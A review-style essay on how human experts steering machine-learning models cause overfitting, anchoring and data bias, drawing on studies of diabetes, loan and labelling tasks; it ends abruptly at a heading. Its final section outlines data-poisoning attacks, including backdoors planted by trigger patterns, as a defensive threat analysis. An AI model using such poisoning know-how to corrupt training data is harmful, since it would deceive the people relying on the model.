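Dwork and colleagues wanted analysts to be able to consult a test set, or holdout set, many times without overfitting to it. They first showed how ordinary reuse can lead to overfitting. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 variables, and assigned the labels at random, so that no model could be right more than half the time on new cases. A hypothetical analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution. A model built from 500 of these variables was over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout set, but no better than chance on fresh data.

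Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate the current model is.
2. The algorithm computes the answer on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, for example four points, to which it adds a little random noise.
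3. If the difference is below the threshold, the analyst receives the training score. She learns that the two sets roughly agree and nothing more.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, she has overfitted. She receives the holdout score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Adding noise, a technique borrowed from differential privacy, which protects individuals in published statistics, hides the influence of any single holdout case. The answers therefore do little to favor an edit that succeeds only because of a few particular patients. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried information, the analyst still found a good model with it.

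The method suits large datasets. The number of questions it can answer can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are so large that guaranteeing answers to ten questions within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one instance of overfitting, takes about four million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser ones. That experiment still had 10,000 holdout cases, so it doesn't show that the method would work with 154.

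Flexible models can also use up the budget quickly. The gap between training and test accuracy in *EXMOS* already equals the four-point threshold. XGBoost, one of the algorithms the researchers rejected, scored 100% in training and 73% on the test set, so almost every question about it would use some of the budget. However, the theorem does not require the first estimate to come from the training set. A steering system could therefore show the development score freely and use Thresholdout to check it against a sealed set, using the budget only when the two disagree.

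### Options for smaller datasets

A simpler idea comes from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, points to an algorithm by Blum and Hardt for keeping such a leaderboard accurate. The algorithm updates an entrant's best score only when a new submission beats it by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A steering dashboard could do the same. The healthcare workers would then have seen no change in the score after most small edits. This might have frustrated them, but it would have been closer to the truth than half-point rises and falls.

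*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) focuses on medical algorithms. It treats each proposed change as a statistical test and limits the overall chance of approving even one unacceptable change. Its procedures are meant for small test sets, and in the paper's experiments they approved more of the acceptable changes than existing methods did.

Sunaryono proposes a gate that needs no extra data to decide whether to accept an update. It divides the available records into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them and scores it on the third, then rotates the parts and combines the results. It resamples the combined results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies, and accepts the update only if 95% of the resampled gains exceed half a point. With this gate, false improvements fell to at most 1.7% of accepted updates in every collection, and to none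 in the clinical tasks. A rule this strict must also reject some small but real improvements.

The gate relies on a program that can choose afresh for each pair of parts, which a nurse can't do because she remembers what worked the first time. A hospital could avoid this by scoring three nurses on different thirds of the development data and testing each nurse's edits on the patients she hadn't used, though this would take three times the work.

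The safest test uses cases that didn't exist when the user was editing, and in some fields these are easy to produce. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, studied composers, students and a professional cellist who trained models to turn gestures into sound or to recognise bow movements. These users could test a model at any moment by making a new gesture and hearing or seeing the result. Even when they cared a lot about accuracy on new gestures, the cross-validation score did not always match their rating of the model.

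As a hospital admits new patients, it can test the model on those diagnosed after a nurse's last edit to the training data. She could not have tuned her edits to these patients' results. At ten diagnoses a week, however, it would take more than a year and a half to collect the 870 patients needed to confirm a three-point gain in accuracy.

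## Feedback that repeats what the model has shown the expert

A user can overfit a model without seeing its score. Suppose a steering interface displays the model's estimate that blood pressure probably matters for predicting diabetes, then asks a nurse for her opinion. She sees no reason to disagree and answers that it probably does. If the system treats her answer as independent evidence for relying on blood pressure, it has used the same patient records twice, once to train the model and again when the nurse repeated what she had read on the screen.

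*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) calls this "double use of data". The system shows the user the training data or something it learned from them, asks for feedback, and feeds the answer into the model as if it were independent of the data. This can strengthen a pattern that arose by chance. Testing on new patients could reveal the damage, but it wouldn't recover what the nurse thought before she saw the screen.

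### Dividing out what the expert saw

The correction that Daee and colleagues propose uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 (0.80/0.20), and 0.90 to odds of 9. One multiplies the odds to combine independent pieces of evidence.

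Suppose the model gives a variable a 0.80 chance of mattering, and the expert sees this figure and answers 0.90. A system that treats her answer as independent evidence multiplies the two odds, 4 and 9. The result is odds of 36, or a probability of about 0.97, which is higher than either estimate.

The correction assumes that she used Bayes' rule herself, so her 0.90 already contains the model's 0.80. Dividing 9 by 4 leaves odds of 2.25 for her own contribution. In the paper's terms, if p is the probability she saw and q is her answer, the likelihood that her own knowledge lends to relevance is

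A = (q/p) / [q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p)]

which here is 1.125/1.625, or about 0.69. A value of 0.5 would mean that she had added nothing. Combining her 0.69 with the model's 0.80 returns 0.90, the answer she gave.

The difference matters more when she is less sure than the model:

| Her answer after seeing 0.80 | Result if counted as independent | Her own contribution | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
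| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the expert thinks the model overrates the variable, and the uncorrected system responds by rating it higher still.

### Testing the correction on product reviews

Daee and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the star rating of a kitchen product from the words in a customer's review. They trained it on 500 reviews and tested it on 4,649 others. They recruited 48 students and researchers, then excluded three who had skipped most of the questions or finished implausibly fast. The remaining 45 used sliders to state how likely each of 70 keywords was to help predict the rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates for the other 22, who knew this.

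The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. The error was 1.835 without feedback, 1.744 with feedback from people who had seen the estimates, and 1.705 after the correction. Feedback therefore helped even when the system counted some of the data twice, but double counting limited the improvement to about 70% of what was possible. Double counting can reduce the benefit of feedback as well as cause outright harm. Even the full improvement was small here, reducing the typical error from about 1.35 stars to 1.31.

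The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people, but it may have done more than remove the influence of the displayed estimates. Answers from the group that saw no estimates had an average correlation of 0.33 with the model's figures, presumably because both partly reflected which words matter. Among those who saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46. Removing only the influence of the display should have lowered it to about 0.33, but the correction lowered it to −0.017. The corrected model also outperformed the one built from the answers of people who saw no estimates, which had an error of 1.749. Perhaps the correction also tempered overconfident answers. Applying it to the group that saw no estimates would test this, but the paper reports no such result.

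### Do people reason by Bayes' rule?

The correction depends on how much people rely on the estimate they are shown. Ten of the 22 participants said they hadn't considered the estimates much. If an expert ignored the 0.80 and reached 0.90 by herself, her answer was independent, and 0.97 would be the right result.

The paper lists average answers for the ten keywords on which the two groups differed most clearly. On all ten, the answers of the people who saw the estimates differed from the other group's in the direction the model indicated. The last column below is a calculation of what they would have answered if they had started from the other group's average and followed Bayes' rule.

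| Keyword | Model's estimate | Answer without seeing it | Answer after seeing it | Answer by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| heavy | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| good | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

We can't infer much about any one person from these group averages, but people seem to have moved only part of the way toward the model's estimates, and especially little for "recommend", where the estimate was clearly unreasonable. If so, dividing out the whole estimate removes too much, which would help explain why the correlation fell so far.

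Daee and colleagues concede that users are not fully rational, and that sliders are prone to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. Their second answers were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 when they had plenty of time and 0.48 when they had ten seconds. More experienced people relied on the AI less. Poor AI estimates influenced the experts less than good ones, but still influenced them.

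The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of 560 cases, about 7%, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold changed it to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Some of these experts might have changed their estimates anyway, which can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the task without the AI.

Averaging is the wrong way to combine two estimates of the probability that a variable matters, though it is sensible for two estimates of a percentage. Suppose a nurse privately believes 0.60, sees the model's 0.80 and answers 0.70. If her belief and the model's estimate are independent, combining them should give 0.86, because both favour "yes". The correction divides the model's 0.80 out of her 0.70 and puts her own contribution at 0.37, as if she had thought the variable probably didn't matter, so the final result is 0.70. Treating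 her answer as independent, with no correction, would have given 0.90, which is closer to 0.86, so the correction can make the result worse when people average.

### Experts who correct suggested labels

Double use can also happen with labels, when a model proposes a label, a person corrects it, and the developer trains or tests the model on the result. How far reviewers shift towards the model's proposed labels depends heavily on the task.

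Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers tag quotations from community discussions with themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. When workers had no suggestions, the majority's tags overlapped 40% with those of the language model GPT-4. When they saw GPT-4's tags first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the tags made without suggestions and 0.79 against the tags made with them, although the model hadn't changed. A test set built with the model's suggestions is therefore unreliable, even if nobody uses it before the final evaluation.

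These workers weren't experts, and the themes were open to interpretation. In *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians who outlined air spaces in the skull, corrected a model's outlines and retrained it in batches. They measured overlap by the Dice score, which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. For the air cells behind the ear, the model scored 0.95 to 0.97 against its own outlines as corrected by clinicians, but 0.81 against outlines that experts drew from scratch on a smaller set of scans. The higher score mostly reflects how much of the model's work the clinicians left unchanged. Still, the outlines that two experts drew from scratch scored only 0.80 against each other, so the model may have been about as good as the task allows. Starting from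 its outlines also cut the time needed by 86.5%.

Experts do sometimes depart from the model's suggestions. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, 90% of the lesions that remained after correction came directly from the AI's first attempt, but one senior annotator added 20 haemorrhages, roughly doubling the AI's count. The other two annotators added one haemorrhage between them. The senior annotator had also marked more haemorrhages than colleagues when working without the AI, so seeing the AI's output did not remove that tendency.

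*Digital Registrar* offers firmer counter-evidence. Two pathologists extracted facts from cancer reports by editing a language model's draft, then repeated 196 cases without the draft. Their agreement with each other barely changed, with a median difference of zero. Experts are probably less swayed by a model's suggestions when extracting written facts than when judging themes or blurred edges. The comparison also doesn't measure how close either pathologist's answers were to the model's.

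The number of edits people make to a model's suggestions is a poor measure of how independent their judgments are. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video accepted only 24% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged. The paper points out that they may still have based their segments on the structure the AI proposed instead of building their own.

The effort required to disagree also affects feedback. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer of them. This didn't lower their overall accuracy, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus for accuracy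 made no difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A domain expert should catch more of the second kind if she looks for them.

### How explanations and feedback change reliance

Steering interfaces explain the model because people can't easily fix what they don't understand, but the explanations also give them something to copy. *No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, reports two experiments, each with 180 people, on a program that sorted emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball. Some participants gave feedback by naming the three most useful words in each email, and half of them first saw the three words that had most influenced the program.

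People who saw a model's explanation chose more of the model's own words than people who saw none. With a weak model, which was right about 76% of the time, those words made up 28% of their choices, compared with 21% for people who saw no explanation. With a strong model, right about 94% of the time, the shares were 52% and 40%. The feedback added nearly ten points of accuracy to the weak model and between one and two to the strong one, and these gains were almost the same with and without explanations. The extra copying therefore did no measurable harm in this simple task.

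The weak model's explanations exposed its poor reasoning, and people who saw them trusted it less, so explanations don't always make people rely more on a model. Being able to give feedback made people trust the weak model more. With the strong model, asking people for words without showing them an explanation reduced their trust.

Correcting a model can reduce a person's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people a simulated system that drew boxes around faces. Those who fixed the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the session. The researchers suspect that fixing errors makes them easier to remember.

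The effect seems to depend on what people correct. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found it again with boxes, but not when people adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic. In the word task, participants thought the system was improving although its accuracy never changed. A nurse's choice of variables is more like the word task, so she may be more likely to think the model is improving when it isn't than to become suspicious of it. Some suspicion would be useful, since the sceptics in Beck's experiment caught more errors.

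### Ask first, hide the estimate or model the user

The most direct remedy is to record the expert's opinion before she sees the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that did this to avoid anchoring, then used the model to catch what people had missed.

Some evidence suggests that the first answers are good. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once without an AI and once with it. In the AI session, the students gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and could then revise theirs. Their first answers were 60.4% accurate, the same as in the session without AI. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they corrected 184 wrong answers and changed 59 right answers to wrong ones.

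But "right" here meant agreement with labels from the same public collection that the AI had learned from. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology trainees relabelled the images and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, the AI helped 61 times and did harm 40 times, judged by the panel's labels. Much of the AI's apparent benefit came from steering students towards the collection's labels on images that the panel couldn't settle. The panel members often disagreed at first, so their labels aren't definitive either, but the case shows that keeping first answers isn't enough if the labels used for scoring come from the same source as those used to train the model.

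Asking first takes extra time and works only once per person. After the first round of steering, the nurse has seen the dashboard, so her later opinions about the same variables are no longer independent of it. A colleague who hasn't seen the dashboard could give an independent opinion.

Hiding the model's estimate from the expert takes less work than correcting the feedback afterward. In Daee's experiment, people who never saw an estimate gave feedback about as useful as the uncorrected feedback of those who did. Hiding it suits a single round of questions about what matters in medicine, but not a nurse who needs to see what the model has learned to find out where it has gone wrong.

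Modelling the user requires no extra work from her and gave the best predictions in that experiment, but it needs an accurate model of how she uses the estimates she is shown. Instead of assuming she follows Bayes' rule, a system could ask her about a few variables both before and after showing the estimates, measure how much her answers change, and apply that to her other answers.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to manual steering as the Leuven group built it. A nurse who drops blood pressure because the dashboard ranks it low removes the whole column, rather than giving a probability that the system could discount. A ranking that may have been an accident of 768 records then becomes final. For an interface like this, the most practical choice is to record her views before she sees the dashboard. The system could prompt her for the variables she expects to matter and the values that look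 wrong, then store her answers beside her later edits. If she drops a variable she had called important, someone can ask her why.

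## How an expert's choices can bias the data

An expert can distort a model even if she copies nothing from its dashboard. She may remove patients who seem unusual, or "correct" a strange value that was already right.

### A higher score and a group that fares worse

Suppose a hospital plans to use a diabetes model on 1,000 patients, 100 of them older, and the model is wrong about 20% of the patients in each group. A nurse removes older patients' records from the training data. The retrained model no longer has to fit both groups, so its error falls to 18% among younger patients but rises to 30% among older ones.

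| Patients | Errors before the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 900 younger | 180 (20%) | 162 (18%) |
| 100 older | 20 (20%) | 30 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 192 (19.2%) |

Overall accuracy has risen from 80% to 80.8%, while an older patient's risk of a wrong prediction has gone up by half.

The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic behind them is general. If a group makes up a share s of the patients, and the error among everyone else falls by g points, the group's own error can rise by as much as

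g × (1 − s) / s

points before overall accuracy drops. For the older tenth of these patients that is 2 × 0.9/0.1, or 18 points, so even an error rate of 37% would have looked like progress. If the group were 1% of the patients, the model could be wrong about every one of them and the score would still go up.

Removing a group from the training data doesn't always make the model's predictions worse for that group. If glucose predicts diabetes in the same way at every age, the model loses little by learning only from younger people. Removing older patients does harm when the disease looks different in them, which is also when a knowledgeable nurse is most likely to think they don't belong in the table. She may be right that they need their own model, but they are worse off if the hospital keeps using this one for them. Reporting the error for each age group would reveal the problem if the test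 set included enough older patients.

### Which zeros are mistakes?

A slider removes recording errors and unusual patients alike, so the user has to tell them apart. The zeros in the Pima diabetes data show how hard this can be. *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models* counts 5 women with a glucose level of zero, 35 with a blood pressure of zero and 11 with a body mass index of zero, all impossible values. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* also reports 227 zeros for skin thickness and 374 for insulin. It gives 27 for body mass index, but *Medical-informed machine learning* lists 1.43% of those values as missing, which comes to 11. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025) follows the common practice of treating zeros in these five columns as missing but keeping those for pregnancies,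 which are usually genuine.

Insulin is recorded as exactly zero for 374 of the 768 women, which suggests that nobody ran the test, though a doctor might hesitate to dismiss a single reading near zero because some people with diabetes produce very little insulin. The effect of dropping the women with zeros depends on why clinics skipped the test. If they skipped it at random, dropping these women mostly just shrinks the dataset, but if they skipped it for women who seemed healthy, the remaining group will be sicker than the people the model will be used on.

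In manual steering, a nurse who moves the lower limit for insulin just above zero deletes 49% of the table. If she does the same for pregnancies, she deletes every woman who has never been pregnant. *SmartEdge* (2025) made a milder version of the first edit by removing women with zeros for skin thickness, blood pressure or body mass index, which cut the table from 768 records to 537. This removed 33% of the diabetic women and 28% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper seems to have overlooked the insulin zeros. Only 394 women in the full table have an insulin reading above zero, so at least 143 of the remaining 537 must have a reading of zero.

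AI experts often keep the patients and fill the gaps instead. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) marked the impossible zeros as missing and replaced them with the column median. It then pulled extreme values back to limits based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. Both steps are common, but in that order they would remove most of the variation in the insulin column. About 197 of the real readings lie below the median and 197 above it. After the filling, the middle 384 of the column's 768 values would be 374 copies of the median and about five real readings on either side, so the interquartile range would be tiny. The usual limits lie 1.5 times that range beyond the quartiles, so most of the real readings would count as extreme and end up close to the median. A clinician who looked at the result would see hundreds of women with almost the same insulin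 level and would probably question it.

An AI expert is better placed to catch some mistakes. *An Ensemble Approach for the Prediction of Diabetes Mellitus* used a separate median for each diagnosis, filling missing glucose values with 140 for diabetic women and 107 for the others. This leaks the diagnosis into the data. In the insulin column, nearly half of the women would receive one of two numbers that give away their diagnosis, and the model could learn to look for those numbers. Nobody can fill a new patient's missing values this way, because her diagnosis is what the model has to predict.

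Bhattacharya and colleagues chose this dataset partly for its zeros, to see whether healthcare experts could find and correct such faults. But they mainly measured accuracy, so the results don't show how many participants removed the impossible zeros and kept the real ones.

### Dropping a variable but keeping its proxies

Someone who worries that a model treats people differently by age or gender may drop that column from the data. This often fails because other columns carry much of the same information. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024) gives the example of a model that is not given gender but can partly infer it from height, weight and body mass index.

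In the diabetes data, the number of pregnancies could stand in for age, since older women have had more time to have children. If a nurse drops age to keep it from affecting predictions, the model may give pregnancies some of the weight that age used to have. It might then underestimate the risk for a woman of 60 who has never been pregnant, because her data would resemble a younger woman's. If the nurse also deletes age from the hospital's records, nobody can check afterwards how the model's errors vary with age.

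### Choosing which cases to label

When experts supply the labels, they often choose the cases too. Suppose one patient in ten has diabetes, and a doctor labels 200 charts, picking 100 patients with diabetes and 100 without to provide plenty of examples of both. The odds of diabetes in these charts are even, but the real odds are 1 to 9. A model trained on them will therefore give every patient odds that are nine times too high. If it gives a patient a 50% chance of diabetes, the real chance is 10%.

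A developer who knows how the doctor chose can fix this by dividing the odds by nine. The bias is harder to fix if she picked the clearest examples, as a good teacher might. The model then learns nothing from borderline patients, and reweighting can't make up for charts she never labelled. If the test set comes from the same 200 charts, it will contain only easy cases and the model will look better than it is.

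The order of a list can also affect which cases people label. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which participants could comment on whichever loan applications they liked. The researchers didn't shuffle the list, and many participants commented on the same applications. The training data gained repeated copies of a few applicants, sometimes with conflicting labels, and nothing about most of the others.

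### Experts who check artificial patients

In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya and colleagues had 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other healthcare workers test their system for generating artificial patients. The test used a different diabetes dataset, with 4,303 patients and 17 variables. Participants had up to 30 minutes to make the groups in the dataset more equal in size without lowering the model's accuracy or data quality.

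Of the 35 participants, 31 improved the representation rate, by about 4% on average. Accuracy rose for 24 of the 35, by an average of 2.1%, and did not fall for any of them. The researchers also ran an automatic search for the settings that gave the best representation, which raised accuracy by 0.86%. They report that the participants' average gain was 1.3% higher, but this figure seems to include only the 24 whose accuracy rose. With the other 11 included, the lead would be about 0.6 points.

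This is decent evidence that experts can add records for small groups without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that those groups benefit. The representation rate only counts records, so a hundred bad artificial patient records raise it as much as a hundred good ones. The results also give accuracy only for all patients together, not for each group.

The participants' corrections seem to have affected the accuracy. Those who raised it edited diagnostic measurements, such as glucose, over 28% more than those who didn't, although both groups made a similar number of edits in total. One participant described fixing "weird values like a very low BMI, yet very high SBP" (systolic blood pressure), because thin patients generally have low blood pressure.

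That is a reasonable rule, but some thin people have high blood pressure. After the experts' work, the data contained fewer outliers, and the variables were more strongly correlated. The researchers take this to mean that the experts restored medical relationships that the original table didn't fully show. But the same changes would appear if the experts had edited the artificial patients to look like textbook cases. A model trained on such records could become worse at recognising atypical patients. Comparing the correlations in the edited records with those in a fresh sample of real patients would help to settle the question.

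Profession seems to have shaped the choices. Physicians gave roughly equal attention to every type of variable when generating patients, while nurses gave less to diagnostic measurements and the other workers gave less to lifestyle. Physicians improved the representation rate more than either of the other groups, and people with over five years' experience of diabetes care improved it more than those with less. The groups were small, and neither profession nor experience made a significant difference to accuracy. Still, if a hospital gave the job only to nurses, they would probably neglect many of the same variables, and adding more nurses wouldn't fix that.

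Some participants generated over 50,000 artificial patients, which would make up about 92% of the records if added to the original table. The unedited artificial data also tended to be worse when participants requested more artificial patients than there were real ones in the group. An algorithm that generates 1,000 artificial patients from 20 real ones still has data on only 20 people, and it may repeat whatever was peculiar about them. The system displayed a warning about this but let participants continue, and Bhattacharya and colleagues now recommend a strict upper limit.

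### Retraining a loan model on complaints of unfairness

In the loan study, people tried to remove bias by judging individual decisions. They were members of the public, so the results apply more to feedback in general than to experts. In the first experiment, 58 people spent 20 minutes looking through a model's decisions on loan applications and marked some as fair or unfair. They could also change how much weight the model gave to each fact about the applicant. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback in several ways. In one, they reversed each decision that somebody had marked unfair and added the case to the training data.

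In the second experiment, 66 other people did a similar task, but the system retrained the model as they worked and showed them how its fairness changed. One measure they saw was the demographic parity ratio, which is the acceptance rate of the least accepted group divided by that of the most accepted group. A ratio of 1 means the model accepts all groups equally often. The table gives the results of adding everyone's reversed decisions to a single model. The two experiments used different samples of the data, so their starting points aren't comparable.

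| Measure | First experiment: before | After | Second experiment: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Parity ratio by gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Parity ratio by marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Parity ratio by age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The feedback in the first experiment made the model slightly more equal on all three counts. In the second, participants could see the effects of their feedback, but the model became less equal by gender and age. When the researchers also included the changed weights, the ratio for age fell to 0.53. Taka and colleagues also retrained a separate model on each person's feedback. In the first experiment, about a quarter of participants made their own model less equal by gender.

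The fall in accuracy is unsurprising and not clearly a fault. The original labels recorded whether a client had difficulty repaying. When the researchers reverse a refusal that somebody thought unfair, the new label records that person's view that the applicant deserved a loan. The model then learns from both kinds of label, but it is still tested only on how well it predicts difficulty repaying.

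It is also unclear what the participants were trying to achieve. The weight they changed most often was the one for whether the applicant owned a car. Of the 49 people who adjusted any weights in the first experiment, 39 changed that one, cutting it by 63% on average, perhaps because they thought a car had little to do with repaying a loan. None of the group fairness measures covered car ownership, so a participant could have made the model fairer by her own standard but less fair, or no different, by the researchers'.

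### Naming a model's shortcut

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asks users to describe what a model's mistakes have in common, a simpler task than judging each case. It shows the user photographs from one category, with those the model classified correctly on one side and its mistakes on the other. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." For example, if a model relies on the background to recognise water birds, the user might notice that it fails when there is a forest behind them, and type "forest".

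A second model, which matches text to pictures, uses her answer to divide that category's training photographs into those that fit the description and those that don't. The system then retrains the classifier to reduce

max(error on photographs that fit, error on photographs that don't)

where "error" is the average training loss. Ordinary training reduces the average over all photographs, so a small group counts for little. Here the worse-served group decides the result, however small it is. A rule like this would have rejected the nurse's edit in the first example, because the worse of the two error rates went from 20% to 30%.

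Twenty-six non-experts tried it on two collections of photographs, one of land birds and water birds and the other of celebrities, whom the model had to classify as blond or not. The participants needed less than three minutes per collection on average.

| Collection and training | Accuracy in the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% |
| Birds, after feedback | 69.8% | 84.1% |
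| Celebrities, ordinary training | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Celebrities, after feedback | 83.7% | 93.2% |

The feedback improved accuracy for the worst group in both collections but lowered average accuracy. If these participants had used the dashboard from the diabetes studies, with the same instruction to maximise accuracy, they would have had to undo their corrections. This would have been reasonable for the birds, where average accuracy fell by 12 points and the worst group gained only six.

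The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Each participant wrote several descriptions, and the researchers used the one that worked best for the worst-performing group. A user could make that choice only if she already knew what the groups were. In the celebrity data, balancing the two hair categories in training had already raised accuracy for the worst-performing group to 65.8% without any feedback. The researchers knew that the model confused hair colour with gender, but the participants also discovered that it kept misclassifying people with "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair.

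The method only works for faults that people can see and put into a few words. Lee and colleagues report that some participants noticed only large objects, while others wrote comments as general as "the model is wrong". They also say that the method can't handle failures that require specialised knowledge, partly because the model that matches text to pictures has little information about fields such as medical imaging. A radiologist may see that a model relies on marks left by one hospital's scanner, but this system might not recognise those marks when she names them. No participant had expert knowledge of the pictures, so the study doesn't show how much better a radiologist would do.

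### When experts disagree and nobody can check

Most disagreements about the diabetes data can eventually be settled by checking whether the patient developed the disease, but no similar check shows whether a loan decision was fair. In the second loan experiment, 31 of the 66 participants said that people should receive the same treatment whether or not the law protects their group. Another 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine said that similar people should get similar decisions. If groups differ in income, a model that treats everybody identically will usually accept them at different rates, so people who hold the first two views can give opposite feedback on the same application.

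Disagreement of this sort shows that the label depends on who gives it, not that anyone is biased. If a developer uses one person's labels for both training and testing, the "accuracy" is the model's agreement with that person, and another expert might score the same model much lower. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a tool that lets people rearrange how a model groups its data. It warns that the model treats this input as ground truth, and that relying on one person or a small group can fit the model to their beliefs. A setting in the tool controls how strongly the person's changes count against the original labels. The paper uses 0.5, which still gives one person a great deal of influence.

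The obvious remedy is to ask several experts and take the majority view, but how much this helps depends on why they make mistakes. Suppose there is a right answer, and each of three experts misses it 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together in only

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10% of cases. If all three learned the same mistaken rule in training, they will be wrong about the same patients, and the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. They would also agree perfectly, so high agreement can be a sign of a shared assumption as well as of a clear case. If nurses tend to discount insulin, as one participant in *EXMOS* said they do, a panel of nurses could drop that column without an argument.

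Developers can learn more from a disagreement if they find out what caused it. If an expert gives a different answer when she sees the same case a month later, she was probably unsure or careless. If two experts agree once both have seen the patient's full history, one of them lacked information. If they still disagree, and doctors tend to give one answer and nurses another, they may have learned different rules or may be answering different questions. A doctor may label a patient "high risk" because the patient is likely to develop diabetes, while a nurse may use the same label because the patient is unlikely to come back for another test.

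A majority vote discards information about how much the experts disagreed. If three of five experts call a patient high risk, the table records "high risk", just as it would if all five had agreed. The developer could instead train the model on the proportion, 0.6, so that it learns to make less confident predictions about such patients. This works when the experts are unsure about the same question. If the doctors and nurses are answering different questions, 0.6 combines answers to both and doesn't measure either one, so it would be better to give each question its own column.

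## Deliberate manipulation through an editing interface

Bhattacharya and colleagues warn of manipulation and misuse but don't describe an attacker. How serious the danger is depends on what an attacker wants and whether the interface lets them do anything they couldn't do without it.

### What an attacker might want

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on training data by their goal. An untargeted attack makes the model worse for everybody. A company might use one to discredit a rival's diabetes model. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen cases, perhaps one patient or one group, and leaves other predictions unchanged. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image, and the model otherwise works normally.

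An untargeted attack is the easiest to notice, because the accuracy on the dashboard falls. The other kinds can leave it almost unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish between attacks that change labels, attacks that change the other values in a record, and attacks that do both or add invented records. Manual steering allows none of these, only deletion. Deletion is a poor way to plant a backdoor because the model would have to be trained on records that pair the trigger with the wrong answer, and the attacker can't add such records. The Leuven group's later system for generating artificial patients is more exposed, because its users can create thousands of records and edit their values.

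### Who could get at the data

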